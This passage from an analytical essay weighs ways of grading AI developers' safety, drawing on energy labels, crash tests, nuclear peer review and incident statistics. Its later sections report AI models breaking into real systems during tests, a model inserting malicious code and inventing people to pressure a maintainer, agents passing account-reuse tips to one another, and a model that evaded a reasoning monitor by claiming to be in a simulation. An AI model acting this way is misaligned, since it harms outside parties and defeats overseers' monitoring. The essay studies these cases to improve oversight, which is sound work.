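The institute's views could also affect the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates with similar concerns. Reviewers with these concerns might grade every company harshly without changing the ranking. But on one indicator, companies earn credit for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A careful company could reject that policy position.

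Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies like itself that publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so that customers can run the models and add their own controls. The complaint is partly fair, because the index grades the developer and not the controls that a bank or hospital adds. But it doesn't explain why Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments, has published no safety framework.

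The two assessments rank the five companies they share in almost the same order; only Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. Two unrelated rankings of five companies would agree this closely only about 4% of the time, but these two are related. The index's four indicators for safety frameworks follow SaferAI's four areas, and SaferAI gave the institute the evidence behind its ratings, although the institute's reviewers did their own grading. This overlap doesn't explain all of the agreement, because leaving the frameworks grade out of the index doesn't change the order of the five companies. But both groups also drew on many of the same public documents, so a company that writes well about safety could impress both.

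The assessments rank Google DeepMind and Meta differently because each measures something different. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead because its framework made more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind's relied more on discretionary wording. The index also covers research, testing and conduct, and puts Google DeepMind well ahead.

A better check is to attack the models. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, attacked four developers' models under identical conditions. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards against misuse held up far better than Google's and xAI's. This fits the grades, but two unrelated rankings of four companies would agree on the top two by chance one time in six. The test also covers only one kind of safeguard and gives little evidence about whether a model might break out of a test environment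 on its own.

The most important check would be whether companies with higher scores have fewer serious incidents. Stelling and colleagues say better frameworks could make AI substantially safer if framework quality is linked to lower risk, but they assume this link without testing it. The index doesn't compare its grades with later incidents either. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the best grades, have both disclosed break-ins by their models. But comparing them with other developers would be fair only if every developer looked equally hard for incidents and reported what it found.

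Until someone makes that comparison, an insurer can treat a large gap in grades as modest evidence that one developer is more careful than another. It can't convert a grade of 2.66 into an annual chance of a severe incident, which it would need to set a premium.

### Ranking first and being safe

A ranking can stay the same while every developer becomes more dangerous. If the annual risks of the six developers in the earlier example all doubled, the safest would still come first, but the expected number of severe incidents would rise from 0.24 to 0.48 a year. The institute tries to avoid this problem by asking reviewers to grade against absolute standards. The best overall grade in its summer index was only a C+, and the best for existential safety was a D+.

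Even an absolute grade for safety practices doesn't measure how dangerous a company's models would be without those practices. Suppose one developer's powerful model would cause ten severe incidents a century with no safeguards, and its excellent safeguards prevent 80% of them. Another developer's weaker model would cause one a century with no safeguards, and its poor safeguards prevent 10%. The first developer deserves the better grade for its practices, but its model would still cause two severe incidents a century, compared with 0.9 for the second developer's model.

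This distinction matters for a public dispute about Anthropic. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It argues that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build AI that improves itself without human control, despite warning about it, and that it has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation. Six days later, the statement had more than 1,000 signatures, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

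The signatories include Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the chair and president of the Future of Life Institute, whose index had put Anthropic first in July. David Krueger, one of the index's seven reviewers, signed too. The index finds Anthropic's practices better than other developers', while the statement says that Anthropic isn't safe, and both could be true of a company with a C+. The statement singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as a safety company, but it also says that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race and does not claim that they are safer.

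The statement reports no new tests, so the number and fame of its signatories add little evidence about how risky Anthropic is. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, observes that the signatories rarely agree about AI, and they include people who want it built as fast as possible. Some may object more to Anthropic's power or lobbying than to its safety record.

Anthropic has defended its record partly by comparing itself with other developers. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson who said, after a researcher resigned in September, that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". FAR.AI's tests support that claim, but it doesn't answer critics who think the whole industry's safeguards are too weak. The day after the statement appeared, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the stock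 exchange that "an obsession with safety" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). His remarks did not address the statement's specific charges.

Investors and customers could easily assume that the top-ranked developer's safety practices are adequate. A published ranking would mislead fewer of them if it always appeared beside an absolute standard, such as the level of practice that the reviewers would consider adequate.

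### Weakened promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute also reports that the four highest-graded companies in its index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment in February 2026, and now makes any pause depend partly on what competitors do. One reviewer noted that OpenAI's current framework also lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and that Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

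Stelling and colleagues found that developers had weakened other promises too. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind released a new version of its framework without some of the numerical thresholds and the names of the bodies responsible for oversight. Neither company clearly justified the changes. Anthropic published a long explanation when it dropped its pause commitment, so the MisAnthropic Statement's claim that the company "quietly" weakened its pledges is unfair on this point.

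The main argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals and barely reduces overall risk. In the six-developer example, a year's pause by the developer at 4% would cut the expected number of severe incidents from 0.24 to 0.20 at best, and by less if its customers moved to a riskier rival. That reduction is small for a company that might lose its place in the market. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* warns of a cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which encourages companies to loosen their commitments further. Rules that measure a company's risk against its competitors' could have the same effect, because each company that relaxes its standards lets the others relax theirs.

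The theory of effort offers another explanation. A company can keep the credential by publishing a framework, even if the framework doesn't include a promise to pause. All four companies still had a framework after weakening it, so they were like the developer two points above the bar, which saves money by falling back towards it and keeps its certificate. If customers and governments had rewarded the stronger promise, the companies would have lost those rewards by dropping it.

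But the companies might have done the same without a shared credential, because a promise to pause becomes more expensive as models approach the danger threshold. If the promise brings a company goodwill worth $100 million a year, and a pause would cost it $5 billion, then a 1% yearly chance of having to pause gives the promise an expected cost of $50 million a year, and it is worth making. Once that chance reaches 10%, the expected cost is $500 million a year, and a company that cares only about profit will drop the promise whatever certificates it holds.

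A weaker promise also doesn't prove that a company is making less effort. The company might spend more on safety than before while refusing to make binding commitments. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare similar developers that faced the same competition but held different credentials, much as the eBay studies compared categories of sellers. There are too few frontier developers to make that comparison.

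Publishing grades did not prevent the retreat either. The institute had been grading companies since November 2024, before any of the changes described here. Its reviewers criticised Anthropic's changes in particular, but in July 2026 the company got the same C+ as in the previous edition and still ranked first.

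## Grades and moving bars that keep telling developers apart

The reviewers behind the AI Safety Index had to rely mostly on what companies chose to disclose. A certifier with the right to inspect developers could grade them more reliably. It would first have to decide how many grades to give, where to set the cutoffs, when to move them, and who may see the results. Certifiers of household appliances, cars and nuclear power stations have been making these decisions for decades, with mixed success.

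### How many grades, and where the cuts go

For the six developers with annual chances of a severe incident of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8%, the best single bar explains 79% of the variance in risk. Three grades can explain 91%. If the certifier gives an A for a risk of up to 2%, a B for up to 4% and a C for anything higher, two developers get each grade. Those with an A or a B are half a percentage point from their grade's average and those with a C are one percentage point from theirs, so the squared distances add up to 3, compared with 34 when measured from the overall average. Giving the developers at 6% and 8% separate grades would raise the explained variance to 97%, and a fifth grade would add less than two percentage points.

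Badly placed cutoffs can waste the extra grades. If the certifier gave an A only up to 1% and a B only up to 2%, the C would cover everyone from 3% to 8%, and the three grades would explain 57% of the variance, less than a single well-placed bar would explain.

Certifiers that don't need a seller's cooperation, such as those behind mandatory labels, tend to give finer grades. Harbaugh and Rasmusen point out that Amazon and the technology site CNET, which can review a camera without asking its maker, publish finely graded scores. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for companies that choose to take part, typically keeps its exact results confidential.

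### How far assessment error limits the grades

The examples so far assume that the certifier measures risk exactly. Suppose instead that its measurements have a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so about a third of them are off by more than that. Because both measurements in a comparison have this error, the error in the gap between two developers has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points. The certifier would rank the developers at 1% and 2% in the wrong order about 36% of the time, those at 6% and 8% about 24% of the time, and those at 1% and 8% less than 1% of the time.

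The table shows how much variance each scheme explains as the error grows. The single bar is at 5%, and the three grades are divided at 2.5% and 5%, halfway between neighbouring developers.

| Standard deviation of the error | Pass/fail | Three grades | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 91% | 100% |
| 1 point | 70% | 78% | 87% |
| 2 points | 48% | 53% | 61% |

Here, outsiders learn more from a plain pass on a test with a one-point error than from exact scores on a test with a two-point error, so a certifier on a limited budget should improve its tests before it adds grades. It could halve the random error by averaging four independent assessments of each developer, but it would need 22 assessments of each to put the 1% and 2% developers in the right order 95% of the time. Averaging would not reduce errors that all the assessments share, such as failing to test for a dangerous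 capability.

Exact scores are always the most informative option in the table, because anyone can convert a score into a grade. But that ranking assumes readers know how large the error is. A customer who sees one developer at 3.1% and another at 3.4% will probably choose the first. With a two-point error and no other information, the chance that the first is safer is only about 54%. Printing a range beside each score would help customers who read it.

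Grades hide small, meaningless gaps of this kind, but developers near the boundary between two grades can be given the wrong one. With a two-point error, the certifier would misgrade about two of the six developers on a three-grade scale, compared with about one under pass/fail. It could probably defend no more than three grades until its tests improved.

### Energy labels with an empty top grade

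As products improve, more of them reach the top grades of even a well-designed scale. European energy labels for household appliances once ran from A to G, and the EU later added A+, A++ and A+++ above A. According to EU Monitor, most products on the market were then rated A or higher. A shopper could easily mistake an A for an excellent grade when it had become the fourth best.

In 2017 the European Union replaced this system through Regulation 2017/1369, which restores the A–G scale and sets rules to keep it useful. When the European Commission introduces or rescales a label, it must set the classes so that it expects no product to earn an A at first and most models to take at least ten years to reach one. Where technology is moving faster, it must leave both A and B empty at first. It must review the scale once 30% of units sold are in class A, or 50% are in A and B combined, if it expects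 further technical progress.

A grading scale stays useful for longer if no developer earns the top grade at first. Suppose a certifier grades the six developers from A to E, with an A for a risk of up to 0.5%, a B for up to 1%, a C for up to 2%, a D for up to 4% and an E above that. None of them starts with an A. The table shows the variance that each scheme explains if every developer keeps halving its risk, the certifier never changes its cutoffs and there is no assessment error.

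| Developers' risks | Pass/fail, bar at 5% | Three grades, cuts at 2% and 4% | Five grades, top one empty at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 8% (the original figures) | 79% | 91% | 93% |
| Halved once | 0% | 79% | 93% |
| Halved twice | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| Halved three times | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| Halved four times | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The five grades explain little more than the three at the outset, but they keep telling developers apart through two more rounds of improvement. They would work less well if the industry became more dangerous, because a developer at 8% already has the lowest grade.

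The EU has been slow to rescale its energy labels. The European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026) shows that rescaled labels for refrigerators, dishwashers, washing machines, televisions and lamps have been in shops since 2021. But five product groups with a deadline of August 2023, including ovens and air conditioners, still had no rescaled label in June 2026. The revisions that the Commission completed in 2019 took four to five years, and later ones have tended to take longer. Manufacturers also don't have to report how many units they sell, so officials usually need other data to tell whether a product has reached the 30% trigger.

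Rescaling can also confuse buyers. A refrigerator rated A+++ may get a B or a C on the new scale without using any more electricity, and the two labels are rarely comparable because the test has often changed too. Manufacturers therefore supply both labels for a four-month transition period, and shops then have 14 working days to replace the old ones. A certifier of AI developers would need to print the year of the standard on every grade, or a developer that had improved could look as if it had got worse.

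The European Commission estimates that energy labels and minimum efficiency standards together cut the average household's energy bill by about €317 in 2024, and credits the labels with about 27% of the savings. If that is right, banning the worst products saved much more than grading the rest. The EU also shows the minimum standard on the label. When a standard rules out products in class G, the label for new products shows that class in grey.

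A trigger based on market share would work poorly for six AI developers. Two in the top grade would make 33%, enough to trigger a harder scale, so a developer close to becoming the second could postpone it by delaying an improvement. No single refrigerator maker has that much influence. The regulation also allows up to three years for a review, and a frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time. Tightening the grade cutoffs every year, whatever grades the developers had, would avoid both problems, but the certifier would have to guess how fast safety could improve.

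### Raising the bar for Energy Star

A pass/fail label can also stay informative if the certifier raises its bar. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the American ENERGY STAR label, will generally consider a revision once at least half of the products sold in a category have the label, according to its *How product earns ENERGY STAR label*. A pass/fail result carries the most information, 1 bit, when half of products pass, but starting a revision then makes sense because revisions take time. If the share rose by 10 percentage points a year and a revision took three years, 80% of products would have the label by the end and the result would carry 0.72 bits.

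However, the rule only prompts the agency to consider a revision, and the label's 96% share of the dishwasher market suggests that a label can cover most of a category before the standard is tightened. EPA's *ENERGY STAR Strategic Vision and Guiding Principles* describes the principles for revisions as guidance, not a strict checklist. This lets the agency take a product's price or performance into account, but it also gives manufacturers grounds to contest a revision.

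They did so over windows. The agency proposed a maximum U-factor, a measure of heat loss, of 0.27 for windows in cold northern states. NEEA's *ENERGY STAR Windows Doors and Skylights Version 7.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that the industry objected strongly, arguing that the change would require large investments and make the windows too expensive to pay for themselves. The final standard was weaker than some had hoped. An agency official noted that the share of models that qualify typically falls after a revision but had not fallen notably when this one took effect. The agency began work on the next version in 2014, and it took effect in 2023.

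There are only a few frontier developers, so a certifier that raised its bar could tell in advance which companies would lose their certificates. Any of them could object, as the window makers did, that the new standard cost more than it was worth. The certifier might face less of this pressure if it published the dates and levels of future bars before anyone knew who would miss them.

### Harder crash tests

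The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. When it began side-impact tests in 2003, about one vehicle in five earned a good rating. By the 2020 model year, nearly all did. In 2021 it introduced a side test with a heavier barrier and a higher speed. Only one of the first 20 small SUVs tested earned a good rating, so buyers could again tell apart cars that had looked equally safe.

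The testers had also added a new kind of crash in 2012, in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Of the first 11 cars tested, all luxury or near-luxury models, three were rated good or acceptable. Manufacturers soon strengthened that corner. In 2016 the testers crashed the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings for the driver's side, and only one did well enough for a good rating. They then began to rate the passenger's side too.

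The first change made a familiar test harder, and the second exposed a weakness that the existing tests couldn't have revealed. A certifier of AI developers would need to make both kinds of change. For example, it could give attackers more time to break a model's safeguards and start testing whether models try to escape from their test environments. The SUVs also show why a new test needs variations that manufacturers can't predict.

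Researchers can check crash ratings against thousands of real accidents, which they can't yet do with any grade for AI developers. In 2011 the Insurance Institute found that when another vehicle hit the driver's side, drivers of cars with a good side rating were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars with a poor one. But crash ratings still go out of date. The Fiat Punto earned five stars from the European programme Euro NCAP in 2005 and none in 2017, when the programme tested a car of the same basic design against much tougher standards.

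### Private grades for nuclear power stations

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. All of them are members, so nobody can tell from membership which stations are safest. INPO therefore grades each station from 1, the best, to 5.

After the 2010 spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. A team of about 20 people, many on loan from other utilities, inspected each station every two years, and the whole process took five or six weeks. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every station's grade. An executive whose station had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. About 40% of stations had a 1, between 40 and 50%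 had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4. A 5 would have meant a shutdown, but no station had received one since the late 1980s.

Those grades carried about 1.4 bits of information, far more than the public grades that the federal regulator gives to reactors. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 90 of 95 reactors in the top category for 2025 and the other five in the second. The scale has five categories, as Davies (2026) notes in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*, but a result carries only about 0.3 bits when 95% of reactors share one of them. The regulator checks whether reactors meet federal requirements, while INPO compares them with the industry's best practice.

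The utilities' mutual insurer charges less to stations that INPO gives top grades, and it would probably withdraw cover from a utility that left INPO. INPO's criticism can also lead to executives losing their jobs. In the 1980s its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. The regulator shut the station down, INPO condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives had to leave.

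Outsiders see none of these grades. INPO describes its rules in a national safety report that the regulator, the NRC, released in May 2026. Members may not share reports outside their organisations and are supposed to use what they learn to improve safety, not to gain a competitive advantage. INPO does make sure the regulator learns of any breach of federal rules. The secrecy encourages staff to admit mistakes to inspectors from other utilities, and they might say much less if the results were published. But the public has to trust that INPO is strict. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused it of inspecting some plants without enough rigour and questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry funds it.

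Emergency shutdowns have become much rarer since the 1980s. INPO probably contributed, but it is hard to say how much because every utility belongs to it and regulation also changed after Three Mile Island.

According to the report that the NRC released, the number of stations with low INPO grades has fallen substantially, so the grades now distinguish less between stations. INPO now also assesses "sustainability", which covers whether a station finds and corrects its own weaknesses, trains its leaders and keeps learning. It plots this against current performance and pays most attention to the stations most at risk of decline. A second grade like this would suit AI developers because several have weakened their safety promises while keeping the same credentials.

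The rest of the model would be harder to copy. The Deepwater Horizon commission thought oil companies might be reluctant to let competitors' staff see their technology, and AI developers have at least as much reason to be secretive. INPO borrows about a third of its technical staff from its members and pays its own employees as much as the industry does, which would be extremely expensive in AI. Restricting grades to a small group of users can also fail commercially. Guerra recounts that the first bond-rating agencies made their money by publishing ratings, which readers could easily copy. The agencies could charge the companies they rated only after the railway Penn Central defaulted in 1970 and frightened investors.

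A mixed system might keep some of the candour without hiding everything from the public. The certifier could publish a broad grade for each developer and share its detailed findings only with regulators, insurers and the other developers' safety teams. Developers would still have some reason to hide problems that could lower their public grade, so the certifier would need the right to investigate for itself.

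### Levels of assurance are not levels of safety

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade the audit rather than the developer. Each level describes how thoroughly an auditor has examined a developer and therefore how much confidence the findings deserve. The table uses their estimates from January 2026, and they call the cost estimates highly uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor does | What could still go unnoticed | Cost | When feasible |
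|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Tests one system for a few weeks, relying heavily on what the company says | Any deliberate concealment, and abilities that only skilled testers can bring out | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Spends months repeating some of the company's tests, reading internal records and interviewing staff | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs | $1 million or more | 2026 |
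| 3, high | Monitors the company for years, with full access to its models and the right to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Verifies continuously, with tamper-proof records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

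They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The dates for levels 3 and 4 depended on large investments beginning soon.

An audit's level describes how confident the auditor is in the findings, not how safe the developer is. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Suppose a level 1 audit puts developer A's annual risk at 2%, with an error of 2 percentage points, and a level 3 audit puts developer B's at 6%, with an error of half a point. A customer who assumed that level 3 meant safer than level 1 would choose B, but there is a 97% chance that B is riskier.

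Companies may encourage this mistake. Under the proposal, a developer can correct problems before the auditor publishes, so most published findings will probably be favourable. The corrections would make developers safer, but they would also leave the assurance level as the most visible difference between developers. A developer could then advertise a level 3 audit as if it were an award for safety.

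The levels would be useful alongside a separate safety grade because they indicate how large the error in that grade might be. An insurer could treat a B from a level 3 audit as reliable and a B from a level 1 audit as little better than a guess. Outsiders would probably learn more from moving every developer from level 1 to level 2 than from adding grades, given how much a smaller error helps in the six-developer example. At these prices, each developer would pay less than a million dollars more per audit if the cost of level 2 stayed near its lower estimate.

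The findings of a level 1 audit can also go out of date quickly, because the developer may change its model or loosen a filter soon afterwards. At level 3, certificates would lapse automatically after any important change, so a developer could not keep an A for a model it had since replaced.

### Incentives and disputes at the cut-offs

Extra grades also change which developers have a reason to improve. In the earlier model of effort, a $100 million premium rewarded improvement mainly near the single bar. If the certifier instead uses four cutoffs, two points apart and worth $25 million each, one more point is worth about $12.5 million to any developer in the middle of the scale. All those developers keep improving if a point of safety costs $10 million, but none of them finds the next grade worth aiming for if it costs $25 million. Even at that higher cost, the single bar would still give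 developers just below it a reason to improve.

Grades also give more developers a reason to game the test. Under pass/fail, rehearsing for the test mainly benefits developers near the bar, but with several cutoffs it benefits nearly every developer a little, because more of them can scrape into the next grade. If the certifier also published the score, reaching a cutoff would be worth less, because outsiders could recognise a developer that had only just earned its A.

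More grade cut-offs also mean more borderline results for developers to challenge, and a challenge can invalidate a whole grading scheme. Dyson took the European Commission to court over the energy label for vacuum cleaners because the official test used cleaners with empty dust containers, which hid any loss of performance as the containers filled. The EU's General Court annulled the label in 2018, five years after the case began, and the Commission was still preparing a replacement in June 2026. The separate minimum standards stayed in force throughout. A certifier of AI developers could likewise keep its minimum requirements legally separate from its grades, so that a developer that overturned a grade would still have to meet them.

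## Signals built from incidents, losses and insurance

Dyson complained that the official test behind the vacuum cleaner label did not reflect how the machines performed in use. An outcome-based signal avoids that problem because it counts real events such as incidents, losses or insurance claims. It measures the harm that outsiders care about, and a developer can't improve it by writing a better safety framework. But severe AI incidents are so rare that outsiders would have to wait centuries to compare developers by counting them. Minor incidents are more common, but outsiders usually learn of them only if a developer looks for them and chooses to disclose them.

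### What a clean record is worth

If catastrophes happen at random at an average rate of *r* a year, a developer's chance of going ten years without one is e^(−10*r*), which is 5% when *r* is 0.3. At 95% confidence, a clean ten-year record therefore rules out only rates above about 0.3 a year, or one catastrophe every three years. For a record of any length, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of clean years. Showing that the rate is below 1% a year would take about 300 years of operation without a catastrophe. Six developers would need 50 years to build up that record between them, and it would describe only their average rate.

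A clean record is even less useful for comparing developers. In the six-developer example, the developer with a 1% annual risk of a severe incident is only about twice as likely to go ten years without one as the developer with an 8% risk. An incident would be much more informative, because the second developer is eight times as likely to have one in any given year, but the harm would already have happened.

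A standard formula gives the length of the records that outsiders would need to tell two rates apart:

developer-years in each group = 7.85 × (*r*₁ + *r*₂) / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

The 7.85 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In every row of the table, one developer has twice the rate of the other.

| What outsiders count | Safer developer | Riskier developer | Years of records needed from each |
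|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes | 0.01 a year | 0.02 a year | About 2,350 |
| Serious incidents | 0.1 a year | 0.2 a year | About 235 |
| Precursor events | 1 a year | 2 a year | About 24 |
| Precursor events, more broadly defined | 12 a year | 24 a year | About 2 |

Only the last row is practical for two individual developers, because a developer replaces its models and changes its safety practices long before 24 years have passed.

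### When near misses are a good guide to catastrophes

A precursor event is a minor failure or near miss of a kind that sometimes leads to serious harm. An example would be a model breaking into a real company's computers during a test without doing lasting damage. Outsiders can use precursor events to compare developers' risk of catastrophe if roughly the same share of these events turns into catastrophes at every developer. If that share is 1%, a developer with one precursor event a year has a 1% annual chance of a catastrophe, and a developer with two has about a 2% chance.

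Suppose instead that the first developer's models are more capable, so that 3% of its precursors turn into catastrophes. Its annual chance of catastrophe is then 3%, and it is the riskier of the two despite having half as many precursors. The count also gives no warning of a catastrophe that comes by another route. A terrorist could use a model's advice to make a pathogen without any break-ins beforehand.

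In 2005, an explosion at the oil company BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had treated declining personal injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe. Those rates count accidents such as slips and falls, which have little to do with whether a tank overfills with fuel.

A developer can also reduce the number of precursor incidents without making its models more trustworthy. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after its models misused real websites. This sensible precaution should prevent some harm, but if Anthropic has fewer such incidents next year, outsiders won't know whether its models have improved or just have fewer opportunities to misbehave.

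### Which incidents developers have to report

Outsiders can compare incident rates only if every developer uses the same definition of an incident and reports every case that meets it. The law now requires some reports, but it leaves out most precursors to incidents.

Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. For companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice, this means an initial report within two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

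California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers theft of a model, or loss of control over one, but only if somebody is hurt. Deception by a model counts if it is aimed at getting around the developer's controls, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so California might not have required a report on any of them. All six developers could comply fully and file no reports for years. Outsiders would then learn as little about how the developers differ as they do from six identical certificates.

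The EU code is broader. It also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which companies have five days to report. But neither system gives the public a record for each developer. California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. These totals could show whether the industry is getting safer, but customers and insurers couldn't use them to choose between developers.

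### Counting incidents per opportunity

A developer whose models do ten times as much work will probably have more incidents, so outsiders need to know how many opportunities for harm there were. It is not obvious how to count them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents, or one in 47,000 runs. In September, Anthropic (2026) reported a fourth incident and a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts. The rate fell by a factor of about 2,600, to one in 120 million transcripts, even though the number of incidents had risen.

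Most of the extra transcripts probably came from work where the model had no chance of attacking anyone. A better measure would count only the runs where the model could reach outside systems. Nobody had counted those in advance, because Anthropic and the partner that built the tests wrongly believed the tests had no internet access.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, had a much clearer measure of exposure. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July with seven models and checked every run. In ten runs, a model took actions against real people or organisations that the exercise did not allow. In the worst case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found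 no resulting harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to its Mythos 5 model, which took part in 43 runs, a rate of 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other, out of 35 runs, a rate of 3%. If the two models were equally prone to such behaviour, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

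That calculation treats the runs as independent, but they were not. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. Clustered incidents provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. For example, if every fault produced four incidents at once, outsiders would need records four times as long as those in the earlier table.

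The rates also don't apply to ordinary use. AISI had given the models internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking, and faulty instructions led some agents to believe they couldn't solve the exercise within its limits. But the models faced similar conditions, and the people counting did not work for a developer. If a tester repeated this kind of exercise with the agents sealed off from real targets and from each other, about 430 runs of each model would be enough to tell a 5% rate of forbidden actions from a 10% rate. That might take weeks, whereas waiting for real incidents could take decades. As with any test, though, the model may behave differently elsewhere.

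### Why the developer that searches hardest can look worst

Suppose developer A has ten break-ins a year and finds nine of them, while developer B has 30 and finds three. If both publish everything they find, B will look safer because it reports a third as many break-ins as A, even though it has three times as many.

The 2026 cases suggest that detection does vary this much. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by OpenAI's models. But OpenAI's own staff did not notice for weeks what their models had done, according to a Washington Post story in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Anthropic found its three incidents within two days of starting to look, but it started only because OpenAI had gone public. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests were over.

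Even a deliberate search can miss incidents. Anthropic's July review overlooked a group of transcripts that recorded a break-in from January. The company found them in August while gathering material for METR, the non-profit it had asked to investigate, so the prospect of outside scrutiny helped to uncover the incident. Anthropic also tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught its incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation and the monitor treated the claim as true.

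The wider search reviewed 9.2 million transcripts in detail and found no other incidents as serious as the four. This is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic has now found most of its serious cases from that period. Outsiders have no comparable evidence about developers that have announced no break-ins.

A certifier could correct for differences in detection by planting fake incidents in each developer's logs. If A found 18 of 20 planted incidents and B found two, the certifier would estimate that A detects 90% of incidents and B detects 10%. Dividing the nine incidents A reported and the three B reported by those rates gives the true figures of ten and 30. The planted incidents would have to resemble real ones, which is hard when the next real incident may be of a new kind.

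### What disclosure cost in 2026

Developers also have a reason not to look for incidents, because disclosing one can bring trouble that leaving it undiscovered does not. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder misconduct on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. Claude had submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and run commands on a server through a basic software flaw. The company judged the impact minimal and had briefed the White House. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the episode prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems.

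The consequences in Europe may be more expensive. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies over the summer's break-ins. The investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests for information and is assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but the AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that the Act covers incidents during tests.

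The Commission has good reason to investigate break-ins, and nothing suggests it wants to punish candour. But it can only investigate incidents it knows about, and as Freedman and Hadfield point out, no independent institution would have discovered these if the companies had kept quiet.

A made-up example shows how this affects the incentive to disclose. Suppose a company with $20 billion in sales faces a maximum fine of $600 million. If it discloses a break-in, it has a 30% chance of being fined that amount, an expected cost of $180 million. If it says nothing, it has a 10% chance of being found out and fined the same amount, an expected cost of $60 million. To make disclosure equally attractive, the regulator could raise the fine for a concealed incident to $1.8 billion or cut the fine for a disclosed one to $200 million. Neither change would influence a company that never searched for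 break-ins, since it would have nothing to conceal. Regulators would need to require a search and check its quality.

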